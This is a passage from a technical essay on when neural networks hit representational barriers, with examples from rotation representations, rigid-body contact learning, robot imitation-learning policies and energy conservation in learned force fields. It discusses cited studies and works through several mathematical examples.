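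The largest possible error, 180 degrees, can be very rare. If the network is right everywhere except within an arc of 2 degrees, its output has to drop by 358 degrees inside that arc to get back to where it started. The error then exceeds 90 degrees in half of the arc, or for one input in 360.

The remedy is to output the cosine and sine of the angle as the coordinates of a point, whose direction from the origin gives the pointer's position. Neighbouring pointer positions then always have neighbouring outputs. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) generalise this idea in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*. They define a representation as an encoder $g$, which writes each rotation as a list of numbers, and a decoder $f$, which recovers the rotation, so that $f(g(x))=x$. The representation is continuous if $g$ is. By this definition the cosine and sine give a continuous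 representation, but the single angle does not, because $g$ has to jump from 360 back to 0.

### Rotations in three dimensions

Many programs that track cameras, limbs or robot parts represent three-dimensional rotations as unit quaternions, which are lists of four numbers whose squares add up to 1. A rotation by an angle $t$ about the vertical axis has the quaternion $(\cos\frac t2, 0, 0, \sin\frac t2)$. Every rotation has two such quaternions, $q$ and $-q$, so a network can output either.

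*Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Xiang and Li, 2020) proves that, even with that freedom, any continuous network that receives a rotation and outputs a quaternion is wrong by 180 degrees for some input. Over a full turn, the formula above goes from $(1,0,0,0)$ to $(-1,0,0,0)$, although the object is back where it began. The network receives the same input at both ends, so it gives the same output. The dot product of the formula's quaternion with the network's (the sum of the products of matching entries) therefore changes sign over the turn. Because it changes continuously, it must be zero at some point. The angle between two rotations with quaternions $p$ and $q$ is $2\arccos|p\cdot q|$, so at that point the network is wrong by 180 degrees.

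The same holds for Euler angles, which describe a rotation as three successive turns about set axes. A continuous formula converts Euler angles to quaternions, so a network that avoided the error with Euler angles would also avoid it with quaternions.

Zhou and colleagues prove a broader result, that three-dimensional rotations have no continuous representation with four or fewer numbers. The proof uses a known theorem in topology. The set of all rotations has the same shape as real projective 3-space, which does not fit in four dimensions without tearing or passing through itself, just as a circle does not fit in a line without being cut or folded. Five dimensions are enough. The theorem rules out zero error on every rotation but does not give the size of the error. Xiang and Li's argument gives that size for quaternions and Euler angles.

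Zhou and colleagues recommend six numbers, which are simple to encode and decode. A rotation matrix has three columns, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and the encoder simply drops the last column. To decode, treat the network's six outputs as two vectors, $a_1$ and $a_2$, with three entries each:

1. Divide $a_1$ by its length to get the first column, $b_1$.
2. Subtract from $a_2$ the part that points along $b_1$, leaving $a_2-(b_1\cdot a_2)\,b_1$, and divide by the length of what remains to get $b_2$.
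3. Take the cross product $b_1\times b_2$, which is at right angles to both, as the third column.

For example, the outputs $(0,2,0)$ and $(-3,1,0)$ give the columns $(0,1,0)$, $(-1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, a quarter turn about the vertical axis. These outputs don't have length 1 and aren't at right angles, but the decoder returns a valid rotation unless $a_1$ is zero or $a_2$ is a multiple of $a_1$. The decoder therefore enforces validity as a hard constraint, so the network doesn't have to learn it.

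Zhou and colleagues trained networks to convert rotation matrices into different representations, then used a fixed formula to convert each output back into a matrix. Each network trained for 500,000 steps on 64 new random rotations per step, or 32 million rotations, with complete inputs and no label noise. On 100,000 test rotations, the discontinuous representations had mean errors up to 14 times those of the continuous ones, which use five or six numbers. After training had converged, the largest errors were still above 170 degrees for the discontinuous representations, but no more than 2 degrees for the continuous ones.

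Xiang and Li ran a similar test with four times as many training rotations and 100 million test rotations:

| Network output | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| One quaternion | 0.33° | 179.9995° |
| Euler angles | 0.74° | 179.998° |
| Five numbers | 0.084° | 0.43° |
| Six numbers | 0.023° | 0.090° |
| Four quaternions and a selector | 0.023° | 0.11° |

A mean error of a third of a degree would satisfy many users, but it does not reveal a failure of nearly 180 degrees. The proof covers continuous networks of every size, so this failure is a representational barrier that a larger network cannot remove. The higher mean error is not such a barrier, because a steeper function can reduce it.

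The last row of the table shows another solution. The network computes four candidate quaternions and a score for each, then outputs the candidate with the highest score. Each candidate is continuous and badly wrong for some inputs, but at least one is right for every input. The output can jump when the selection switches from one candidate to another. Xiang and Li prove that three candidates are too few.

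### When the object looks the same from several sides

Six numbers are not enough for some tasks that involve rotations. Xiang and Li also trained networks to estimate an object's rotation from a cloud of points on its surface. When the object had no symmetry, the largest error with six numbers was 3.7 degrees. They then used an object that looks the same after a half turn about any of three axes. Each view has four correct answers, and the network may give any of them, but no continuous function can give a correct answer for every view. The largest error rose to 115.6 degrees and the mean to 4.5. When the network produced four six-number candidates and a selector chose among them, the largest error fell to 3.1 degrees and the mean to 0.74.

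The six-number output can express every rotation, so the barrier here comes from the inputs. Checking that a network can express every answer is therefore not enough. A continuous map from inputs to answers must also exist, unless the architecture includes a selector or another component that can jump.

Some current systems still represent rotations with six numbers. *PosePlaner* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) corrects rough estimates of how a camera moved between two images. Its rotation score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many errors are under 5 degrees and how small those errors are. Replacing the six numbers with a quaternion lowered the score from 48.9 to 43.7 with starting estimates from one program, SuperGlue, and from 29.4 to 20.4 with those from another, LoFTR. SuperGlue's estimates had scored 43.9 before any correction, so the quaternion version did not improve them at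 this threshold.

Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the jump between $q$ and $-q$, which is plausible but probably only part of the cause. Their network predicts the correction to the starting estimate. Many corrections are small, and a sensible choice between $q$ and $-q$ puts the jump far from these, at corrections of 180 degrees. The result is good evidence that six numbers are easier to learn from, but it does not measure the barrier in the proof.

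### Collisions

Rigid objects raise the same problem in mechanics. When a cube lands on a table, its velocity changes almost instantly. If it lands on one corner, the direction it topples depends on whether its centre of mass is slightly to the left or right of that corner.

*ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) illustrates this with a small weight that is thrown upwards from a height of 1 metre and stops immediately if it hits the ground. In free fall, its height in metres after one second would be $1+v-4.905$, where $v$ is its starting velocity in metres per second. If $v$ is below 3.905, the weight has landed by then and its velocity is zero, but if $v$ is just above 3.905, it is still falling at 5.9 metres per second. By the argument for the unit step, a continuous network must be wrong by at least half that speed near the threshold. Pfrommer and colleagues trained a network on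 20 noisy examples, and it smoothed out the jump and predicted that the weight would sink well below the ground.

In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) set out to measure how much of the difficulty of learning contact comes from its abruptness. They used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the ground gives way slightly, like a spring. They threw the same 10-centimetre cube onto ground of three stiffnesses and added small errors to the recorded positions, like those a camera would introduce.

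| Ground | Stiffness $k$ | How far the cube sinks in | Simulator's own prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2,500 | 12 mm | 0.0836 |
| Medium | 300 | 26 mm | 0.0110 |
| Soft | 100 | 40 mm | 0.0032 |

Even the hard ground is far softer than a real table. The last column gives the simulator's own squared error when it predicts the next velocity from a noisy recorded state. This error is 26 times as high on hard ground as on soft, because small errors in position change the predicted velocity more there.

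Each stiffness had its own recurrent network, tuned separately and trained on between 50 and 5,000 throws to predict the next velocity from the previous 16 states. The test error had three parts: the simulator's error, the amount by which training error exceeded it, and the amount by which test error exceeded training error.

The simulator's error accounted for only about half of the training error on hard ground. With the largest datasets, the rest of the training error was nearly ten times as high on hard ground as on soft, and it was higher for networks trained on 5,000 hard throws than for networks trained on 100 soft ones. The gap between test and training error was also about ten times as large on hard ground as on soft. Going from 50 to 5,000 throws shrank that gap more than a hundredfold on soft and medium ground, but less than tenfold on hard. At predicting 50 steps ahead, networks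 trained on 5,000 hard throws did worse than those trained on 50 soft throws, so stiffness raised the need for data at least a hundredfold.

Parmar and colleagues suggest that on stiff ground the gap between test and training error may not vanish even with unlimited data. Their experiment can't show this, since it stopped at 5,000 throws and the gap was still shrinking. It also doesn't separate approximation error from optimisation error. Both raise the training error, and they expected the optimiser to struggle with stiff data. They chose the network's size by comparing 128, 256 and 512 units on 500 throws, where 128 did best, but another size might be best with ten times the data. Their measurements show that learning stiff contact takes much more data and training. The errors are averages, and a continuous function can make the average error near a jump as small as one likes, as the unit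 step shows.

### Learning the distance instead of the jump

ContactNets avoids the problem by having the network learn something smooth. The velocity of a falling cube jumps on impact, but the distance between each corner and the ground changes smoothly. The network learns these distances, and a conventional contact solver works out the forces from them. For each corner, with distance $\phi$ and upward push $\lambda$ from the ground, the solver enforces three conditions:

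$$\phi \ge 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \phi\lambda = 0$$

The corner cannot be below the ground, the ground can push but not pull, and it pushes only where it touches. In the example of the thrown weight, only the height of the ground, $h$, is left to learn. An error in $h$ slightly changes the starting velocity at which the jump occurs but does not remove the jump.

Training needs some care, because predictions that jump as $h$ changes give gradient descent no useful slope to follow. Pfrommer and colleagues instead ask whether any physically reasonable push would explain the observed motion. Let $F$ be the push that the data imply and $\phi = z'-h$ the learned distance from the ground at the end of the time step, where $z'$ is the observed height. The loss for the thrown weight is the smallest value, over all $\lambda\ge 0$, of

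$$\phi^2\lambda^2 + (F-\lambda)^2$$

The left term penalises a push from a distance, and the right term penalises a push that does not match the data. The loss is smallest at $\lambda = F/(1+\phi^2)$, where it equals $F^2\phi^2/(1+\phi^2)$. This minimum is smooth in $h$, and if the ground pushed on the weight, it is zero only when the learned ground is where the weight stopped. The full method adds penalties for sinking into the ground and for friction that does not oppose sliding.

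The ContactNets paper tested its method on 570 real throws of an acrylic cube onto a wooden surface. With 32 throws for training, the method predicted position about as well as an ordinary network trained on 256, and rotation better. The paper reports realistic impacts learned from 60 seconds of recorded motion. The ordinary network's predicted cubes sank into the table by more than 20 per cent of their width on average, and training on more throws hardly reduced this error. The version of ContactNets that described the cube by its corners averaged just under 2 per cent.

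Some of this advantage comes from knowledge unrelated to jumps. ContactNets assumes rigid objects that do not bounce, and all the models in the comparison had the physics of free flight built in. When Pfrommer and colleagues removed the corner-based description and let a network learn the distances alone, the network was hard to train because it could start out with, for example, a ceiling above the cube instead of a floor below it.

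### Do networks need a contact solver?

In *Learning Contact Dynamics using Physically Structured Neural Networks*, Hochlehnert, Sæmundsson and colleagues (2021) are less critical of ordinary networks. They argue that these networks can approximate contact but usually need a lot of data and become inaccurate over long predictions. Their own design adds a separate term for impacts, which a classifier switches on when it detects contact, so the jump happens in a selection, as with the four quaternions. The design worked much better when the training data included a touch signal marking when contact occurred, so part of the difficulty had been missing information.

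Allen, Guevara and colleagues (2023), in *Graph network simulators can learn discontinuous, rigid contact dynamics*, challenged the idea that networks need special parts for contact. They trained general-purpose graph networks, with no assumptions about contact, on only 8 to 16 real throws of a cube, and the networks predicted the cube's path more accurately than highly engineered simulators. The persistent sinking in the ContactNets comparison therefore looks like a weakness of that particular network and its training, since other networks without a contact solver can do well on the same kind of task. Allen and colleagues conclude that rigid bodies pose no fundamental challenge to deep networks with a suitable architecture. That seems right for the accuracy of predicted paths, and it does not contradict the result for the unit step, which concerns the worst error in a shrinking region around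 the jump.

Later work mostly supports them, though papers differ in which parts they leave to the network and which they compute from physics. *Learning Differentiable Tensegrity Dynamics using Graph Neural Networks* (2024), on robots made of rods and cables, reverses the arrangement in ContactNets by using formulas for the smooth forces and a graph network for contact with the ground. *Neural Robot Dynamics* (2025) replaces a simulator's contact solver with a network and reports stable, accurate predictions over more than a thousand steps. *RiCo* (2026) first builds a sparse description of where objects touch, then predicts how each one moves as a rigid body.

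Two other recent systems use an existing simulator. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) corrects a simulator's predictions with readings from touch sensors on a robot's hand. *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) fits MuJoCo to a few real recordings, uses it to generate many more, and trains a graph network on those. The network roughly matches the fitted simulator and reproduces near-instant impacts between cubes. More data of the right kind helped here, although MuJoCo's slightly soft contacts may make the task easier than learning from real impacts alone.

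Noise in the inputs also softens the jump that a network has to learn. In the example of the thrown weight, the recorded starting velocity had a typical error of 0.1 metres per second, so near the threshold the record could not show whether the weight had landed. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is then an average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A continuous network can represent this average because it changes smoothly, by at most about 24 metres per second for each unit of starting velocity. The remaining error is irreducible, and predicting a perfectly sharp jump would increase the expected error. Still, the average describes a weight that falls at perhaps 3 metres per second, when the real one is either at rest or falling at nearly 6. Averaging can do more harm when the output is an action, such as steering left or right around an obstacle.

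## Do robot policies fail because their model class is too simple?

A robot's policy is the function that turns what the robot observes, such as camera images and joint positions, into its next action. In imitation learning, engineers record people or programs doing a task and train a policy on the recordings. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning with the observations as inputs and the demonstrator's actions as the correct outputs. A regression policy is a continuous network trained on the squared difference between its action and the demonstrator's. Since about 2021 many roboticists have moved to more elaborate policies, often arguing that regression policies are too simple to express what demonstrators do.

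### Left, right or straight ahead

Suppose that half of the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle, which we write as −1, and half steer right, written as +1, in exactly the same situation. If the policy outputs $a$, its expected squared loss is

$$\tfrac12(a+1)^2+\tfrac12(a-1)^2 = a^2+1$$

The expected squared error is lowest at $a=0$, which steers the robot straight into the obstacle. With $N$ demonstrations, regression returns their average, which is typically about $1/\sqrt N$ from zero. That distance is 0.1 for 100 demonstrations and 0.01 for 10,000, so more data only brings the robot closer to the middle of the obstacle.

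The failure here comes from the squared loss, which doesn't measure what the engineers want, and not really from the model class. Any ordinary network can compute "always steer left", a constant function that never hits the obstacle. But its squared loss is 2, twice that of driving straight ahead, so training doesn't select it. Driving straight ahead has no approximation error under squared loss. The model class becomes a barrier only if the policy has to reproduce both routes.

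Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, tested this on four simulated navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes. The regression policy took the average route and never succeeded. It also never succeeded on a real surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in either of two ways. Another policy, which had collapsed to a single grasp during training, succeeded 85 per cent of the time, so the robot could succeed without learning both grasps as long as it did not average them.

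### A policy that can jump

The right action can also change abruptly after a small change in the observation. For example, a robot nudging a block must stop once the block has moved far enough. A continuous policy can only approximate such a jump.

*Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) makes the classic case for policies without this limit. Its network takes an observation and a candidate action and outputs a number called the energy, and the robot searches for the action with the lowest energy. In training, the network learns to give the demonstrated action a lower energy than randomly chosen alternatives.

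A smooth energy can produce a jump. Take

$$E(x,a) = (a^2-1)^2 - xa$$

For small $x$, this energy has two valleys, near $a=-1$ and $a=1$. The left valley is deeper when $x$ is negative and the right one when $x$ is positive, so the lowest point jumps from about −1 to about 1 as $x$ rises past zero, even though the energy changes smoothly. Florence and colleagues prove that a continuous energy can represent any policy whose graph is a closed set, including policies that jump or allow several right actions for the same observation. When a network only approximates the energy, the chosen action may jump slightly too early or too late, but it stays close to an action that is right for a nearby observation.

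Florence and colleagues compared the energy-based policy with regression on a real robot, in 60 trials per task. The energy-based policy scored 83 per cent at pushing a block into a slot with 1 millimetre of tolerance, while regression scored 7 per cent. At sorting blocks by colour, they scored 48 and 20 per cent respectively. The two were also compared in a simulation built to isolate jumps, where a particle had to switch from one goal to another. With 2,000 demonstrations, the energy-based policy reached 95 per cent success in up to 16 dimensions, and regression did so in up to 8.

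Jumps may not explain all of these large differences. Regression handled the same kind of switch well in eight dimensions, so the switch alone did not make it fail. The energy-based network also had 10 to 100 times lower error than regression when learning from a few examples to locate a coloured dot in an image, a task with no jump and only one right answer.

### When a smooth policy copies a smooth expert

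*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a different reason to want richer policies, which applies even when the demonstrator is perfectly consistent. The reason is compounding error, in which a small mistake takes the robot to a state that the demonstrations did not cover, where its next mistake may be larger.

In their setting, the learner receives $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each. It cannot practise or ask for more, and it does not know the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the state. The expert is deterministic and smooth. The dynamics are stable, so the effect of a small push dies away exponentially fast, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. The learner must return what Simchowitz and colleagues call a simple policy:

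- its action depends only on the current state
- its average action is smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ and second derivatives of at most $M$
- its randomness, if it has any, is the same in every state.

They construct a family of such problems in which a learner can bring its error on the expert's own states down to about $\varepsilon$. For every method that returns simple policies, however, at least one problem in the family has an expected execution error of at least a constant times

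$$\min\left(1.05^H\varepsilon,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right)$$

The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The second term caps the bound, and the cap is lower for policies that are allowed to be less smooth.

A one-dimensional example from Simchowitz and colleagues shows the mechanism. Let the state $x_t$ be the robot's distance from where it should be, with

$$x_{t+1} = \pm\rho x_t + u_t$$

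Here $u_t$ is the action and $\rho$ is a known number greater than 1, but the learner doesn't know whether the sign is plus or minus. Near zero, a smooth policy is roughly $u=kx$ for a fixed $k$, so each step multiplies the error by $k+\rho$ or $k-\rho$, depending on the sign. Whatever $k$ is, at least one of these factors has absolute value $\rho$ or more. With $\rho=1.1$, an error of 0.001 can grow to 0.12 in 50 steps.

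This small system is unstable when left alone, whereas the full proof uses a pair of stable two-dimensional systems. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate the expert. Near the resting point, the demonstrations vary in only one direction and look identical in the two systems. A smooth policy that copies the expert in that direction amplifies errors in the other direction in at least one of the systems.

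Policies that are not simple can escape. In the one-dimensional example, either $-\rho x$ or $\rho x$ cancels the error exactly, and there are several ways to try both:

- alternate between them from one step to the next
- remember what the first action did, work out the sign, and choose the right one
- toss a coin at each step, which removes the error half the time, though it grows by a factor of $2\rho$ otherwise
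- switch between them according to how far the state is from zero, with many abrupt switches close to zero.

Another remedy is action chunking, in which the policy outputs several actions at once and the robot carries them out before taking a new observation. In a simulation of the difficult two-system construction, ordinary behavioural cloning got worse at the task during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Chunking avoided the exponential growth in error.

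The theorem restricts both the policy class and the data. The expert is itself a simple policy, so the class contains a perfect solution and the approximation error is zero. For a fixed task length $H$, the bound also shrinks towards zero as demonstrations accumulate. The problem is therefore estimation error rather than a limit on what the class can represent, and the number of demonstrations needed to control that error grows exponentially with task length. If $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, every 14 extra steps double the $n$ needed to keep the bound at the same level.

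Different data can also remove the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behavioural cloning avoids the exponential growth if the expert's states are spread widely enough in every direction. But they also prove that no policy class helps when the dynamics may be unstable and have enough dimensions, because the demonstrations lack the information needed to control the system.

### The same network with and without noise

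Many recent robots use diffusion or flow policies. These start from random numbers, called noise, and refine them into an action over several steps, so different noise can lead to different actions. Two common explanations for their success are that they can represent several ways of doing a task and that repeated refinement lets them express more complicated functions.

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, including Simchowitz, 2025) tested both explanations on 28 benchmarks. Earlier comparisons had often given the newer policies better networks, so Pan and colleagues trained flow and regression policies on the same architectures, setting the noise input to zero for regression. Flow was more than 5 per cent better on only a handful of tasks, which demanded high precision. Architecture often mattered more than the choice between flow and regression. On Tool-Hang, a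 simulated task that needs very precise positioning, the best score for regression ranged from 0.31 to 0.73 across three architectures.

If a flow policy has learned to pass an obstacle on both the left and the right, averaging its actions should send the robot into the obstacle. Pan and colleagues drew 64 actions for each observation and used their average. Success fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, from 0.99 to 0.97 on a kitchen task, and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang. These policies evidently did not rely on having several distinct actions to choose from.

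This test examines only the trained policy, so a policy that had learned just one of two demonstrated routes would also pass. Datres and colleagues instead examined the demonstrations, grouping the actions that followed similar observations and estimating the average number of distinct options. The average was between 1.00 and 1.07 for Push-T and the task collections LIBERO and Meta-World, at most 1.23 for the kitchen task, and 2.27 for the tissue-grasping data over the longer of two time spans. So the left-right argument is correct for data with two options, but most standard benchmarks contain little such data.

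Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because observations have many dimensions and demonstrations are few, so two demonstrators rarely act differently in nearly the same situation. A network can then fit both actions with a function that changes quickly between the two situations. If they are right, collecting many more demonstrations could bring the averaging problem back, because the data would more often contain different actions for nearly the same situation.

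To remove any remaining disagreement between demonstrations, they recorded new ones from a trained flow policy with its noise fixed at zero. The results on Tool-Hang were:

| Demonstrations | Flow | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from people | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Deterministic | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Flow still did better, so disagreement between demonstrators cannot explain the whole gap. But the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so disagreement may explain much of it. The remaining 8 points are hard to interpret because the new demonstrator was itself a flow policy and may have been easier for another flow policy to copy.

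There is less support for the explanation that flow policies express more complicated functions. Pan and colleagues prove that if there is essentially one good action for each observation, extra refinement steps cannot make a flow policy's response to changes in the observation arbitrarily steeper. When they measured the trained policies, the regression policy was steeper than the flow policy in all five comparisons, for example 1.71 against 1.41 on Tool-Hang.

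Their most informative experiment is a two-step regression policy, which they call the minimal iterative policy. One network $\pi$ receives the observation $o$, a draft action and a number that marks the step. Training minimises

$$\|\pi(o,0,0)-a\|^2+\|\pi(o,\,0.9a+0.1z,\,0.9)-a\|^2$$

where $a$ is the demonstrated action and $z$ is noise. The left term teaches the network to predict the action from scratch, and the right term to recover it from a slightly corrupted copy. In use, the network makes a first prediction, multiplies it by 0.9, and feeds it back in to get the final action. There is no noise at this stage, so the policy gives one action per observation and cannot represent two options. It roughly matched flow across the benchmarks. On the hardest part of LIBERO it scored 82.2 per cent, against 81.6 for flow and 78.0 for regression.

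Variants of this policy show which parts matter on Tool-Hang:

| Policy | Steps in use | Noise in training | First step trained on the action | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step with noise | 1 | Yes | Yes | 0.54 |
| Two steps without noise | 2 | No | Yes | 0.54 |
| Two steps, only the last one trained | 2 | Yes | No | 0.42 |
| Minimal iterative policy | 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.80 |

The bottom two policies do the same computation when they run, so they have the same model class, yet one succeeds almost twice as often. Approximation error therefore cannot explain the difference, which arises because training selects a different member of that class for each policy.

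The selected policies differ mainly in situations that the demonstrations do not cover. Regression, flow and the two-step policy had about the same error on held-out human demonstrations. When Pan and colleagues disturbed the robot, the actions of the flow and two-step policies stayed closer than those of the regression policy to what experts do in neighbouring states. The researchers do not know why.

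This does not contradict the theorem about smooth imitators, which shows that there are stable systems on which every simple policy fails, but not that typical benchmarks are among them. Modern benchmark policies, including the regression policies here, also usually output chunks of actions, which is one way to avoid the failure the theorem describes. According to both papers, a low error on the expert's states is a poor guide to how the robot will perform once it drifts away from them. The benchmark results do undercut the claim that regression loses to flow on these tasks because it cannot express the required behaviour.

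### Diffusion policies that learn only one way

A policy that can represent two options may still learn only one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, started the Push-T block half a turn from its target, so that turning it clockwise or anticlockwise was equally good. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image in each training batch. Even so, each of ten diffusion policies usually turned the block in one direction, on average 97.6 per cent of the time. Eight of them never turned it the other way in 50 attempts. The usual direction differed between training runs, so the task itself was not biased.

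To test whether the diffusion process was at fault, Zhang and colleagues kept the refinement procedure but replaced the network with a formula calculated directly from the demonstrations. The formula produced both directions about equally often. This rules out the procedure as the cause, but the network might still have been unable to approximate the formula.

A change to training showed that the network could represent both directions, and that ordinary training had failed to find such a solution. Ordinary training corrupts each demonstrated action with randomly chosen noise. Corrupted clockwise and anticlockwise actions then look alike, and the network learns to predict something between them. Zhang and colleagues instead matched actions to noise within each batch to minimise the total distance between them, so similar actions tended to get similar noise. With the same architecture and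 refinement procedure, the less common direction rose from 2.4 to 35 per cent, and performance on the task stayed at 95 per cent.

Losing an option does no harm until something blocks the remaining one, and recovering it can reduce overall success. In a task with four ways of rotating an object, the new training restored one the ordinary policy never used, but that way worked only 40 per cent of the time, and overall success fell from 87 to 73 per cent.

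### A limit that more data does not remove

Diffusion policies can still face a true representational barrier. Vu, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Expressivity and Statistical Trade-offs in Diffusion Policy Learning* for reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from rewards instead of demonstrations. In their model, as the policy refines an action, random noise keeps disturbing it and a learned function called the drift pushes it towards a good value. The drift has a Lipschitz constant of $K$, which limits how sharply the push can change as the action changes.

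Suppose the best action is $c$ and the drift is $K(c-a)$. With unit-strength noise in one dimension, the final action varies around $c$ with a variance of about $1/(2K)$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.22 for $K=10$ and 0.022 for $K=1{,}000$. If the expected reward falls with the square of the distance from $c$, the noise lowers the policy's average reward by an amount proportional to $1/K$.

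Vu and colleagues prove that no other drift with the same $K$ can improve on this rate when $K$ is large. The proof requires noise that neither fades nor grows without limit, and a reward that falls at least quadratically near the best actions. With $K$ fixed, the loss therefore stays above a constant times $1/K$ however much data the policy learns from. The result does not cover the flow policies that Pan and colleagues tested, because those add no noise after the start. It also does not suggest that regression is too simple, since a network that output the best action directly would have no such loss.

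Raising $K$ lowers this barrier but makes the policy harder to learn from a limited sample. In the general bound that Vu and colleagues derive, the best $K$ grows in proportion to $n^{2/(m+6)}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of samples and $m$ is the number of state dimensions. Doubling the best $K$, which roughly halves the bound on the loss, takes 16 times as much data with two state dimensions and 256 times as much with ten.

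## Can a model learn a conservation law or a hard limit from examples alone?

In the robot experiments, training often picked a poor policy from a class that also contained a good one. Something similar happens with conservation laws and hard limits, which every correct answer must obey. A conservation law keeps a quantity constant, such as the total energy of an isolated group of atoms, while a hard limit caps a quantity, such as the speed of a robot near an obstacle. A network may break such a rule because no setting of its weights satisfies it, which would be a representational barrier. More often, many settings satisfy the rule, but training finds one that doesn't.

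### Representing a law and keeping it

Suppose a network predicts how 9 litres of water divide among three tanks. An ordinary network can keep the total at exactly 9 if its last layer computes the third output as 9 minus the other two, so the model class can represent the conservation law. But only a vanishingly small fraction of possible parameter settings satisfy the law, and nothing in the architecture restricts training to them.

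A model can sometimes learn a conservation law from examples alone. Suppose the three amounts in every training label add up to exactly 9, and training finds the exact least-squares fit for the last layer, including its constant terms. The sum of the three fitted outputs is then the least-squares fit to the sum of the three labelled amounts. That sum is always 9, so (if the fit is unique) the predictions add up to 9 for every input, even one unlike the training data. If training stops early, or the labels contain measurement errors that don't cancel, the totals are only close to 9. The argument covers only linear equations, and it doesn't help with a limit such as "no tank holds more than 4 litres" or a law about how outputs change from one input to the next.

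### Forces that add energy from nowhere

Energy conservation in molecular simulation constrains how the predicted forces change with the atoms' positions. A simulation computes the force on each atom, moves the atoms forward by a tiny time step, and repeats. In physics, the force is the downhill slope of a potential energy $V$, so $f = -\partial V/\partial r$, where $r$ is the atoms' positions. The forces therefore do no net work when the atoms travel around a closed loop. Some networks predict $V$ and differentiate it, so they obey this law whatever their weights. Others predict the forces directly, because differentiation typically makes a model two to three times slower to run and three times slower to train.

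Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, compared the two designs. They measured the violation with the Jacobian $J$, the table of how each force component changes with each coordinate, which is symmetric whenever the forces come from an energy:

$$\lambda = \frac{\|J-J^\top\|}{2\|J\|}$$

The ratio $\lambda$ runs from 0, for forces that conserve energy, to 1. On liquid water, it was 0.004 for a direct version of the PET network, which Bigi and colleagues had trained on water, and 0.015 for ORB, a general-purpose model.

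Even a violation of 0.004 can cause a large energy error over time. A particle on a spring that circles the origin anticlockwise feels the force $(-x,-y)$. If a model adds a small sideways error, the force becomes $(-x-\varepsilon y,\ -y+\varepsilon x)$, and $\lambda$ is about $\varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon$. The error always points along the direction of travel, so it multiplies the particle's energy by about $e^{2\pi\varepsilon}$ on each loop. With $\varepsilon = 0.004$, the energy grows by 2.5 per cent per loop and doubles in 28 loops. If the model instead got the spring's stiffness wrong by 0.4 per cent, the force error would be equally large, but the energy would not drift because the wrong force would still come from a potential.

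Water behaved much the same way. In simulations that should have held the energy constant, the direct PET model heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), and ORB heated it about ten times faster. With the energy-derived version, the water's temperature fluctuated around its starting value.

Thermostats, which add or remove heat during a simulation, only partly help. A weak one left the water 12.8 degrees too hot. A strong one reduced the excess to 0.1 degrees but slowed diffusion about fivefold, so the simulation would have to run much longer, which cancels the speed advantage of direct forces. A third thermostat, which adjusts only the total kinetic energy, kept the average temperature within 0.3 degrees of its target, but the hydrogen atoms were 4.4 degrees too cold and the oxygen atoms 9.9 degrees too hot.

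None of this shows that the direct model's class lacks energy-conserving forces. Bigi and colleagues expect larger datasets and more expressive models to make the problem less severe, since the forces in the training data do conserve energy. The model class may partly explain why the direct model had a higher average force error, at 24.8 meV/Å compared with 19.4 for the energy-derived model. A direct model computes the force on an atom from that atom's surroundings. The energy-derived model differentiates a total energy, which also brings in the surroundings of the atom's neighbours and so gives the model a longer effective range.

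Teaching the law through extra examples is harder than teaching a symmetry. Researchers can train a network on rotated copies of each example to teach it that physics doesn't depend on orientation, but no such copies exist for energy conservation. A penalty on $\lambda$ is possible in principle, but computing the full Jacobian takes up to three evaluations per atom. The most practical remedy in the study was a network with both kinds of output, which used direct forces for most steps and corrected them with energy-derived forces on every eighth step. This kept all the temperatures within about 0.1 degrees of their targets, and the simulation ran only about 20 per cent slower than with direct forces alone.

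### What a penalty leaves behind

The usual way to encourage a rule is a soft constraint, an extra term in the loss that grows with the violation. Suppose the gauges on the three tanks each read 1 litre too high, so the data pull the prediction towards $d=(3,4,5)$ although the true amounts are $(2,3,4)$. Training with a penalty of weight $\mu$ minimises

$$\|y-d\|^2 + \mu\,(y_1+y_2+y_3-9)^2$$

Let $r$ be the excess $y_1+y_2+y_3-9$. Setting the derivative for each output to zero gives $y_i = d_i-\mu r$. Adding the three equations and subtracting 9 gives $r = 3-3\mu r$, so

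$$r=\frac{3}{1+3\mu}$$

| Penalty weight $\mu$ | Prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4, 5) | 12 |
| 1 | (2.25, 3.25, 4.25) | 9.75 |
| 10 | (2.03, 3.03, 4.03) | 9.10 |
| 100 | (2.003, 3.003, 4.003) | 9.01 |

Neither a finite $\mu$ nor more readings from the same gauges can remove the excess. If the data agreed with the law, the best fit would have no excess at any $\mu$, and any remaining violations would come from estimation or optimisation error.

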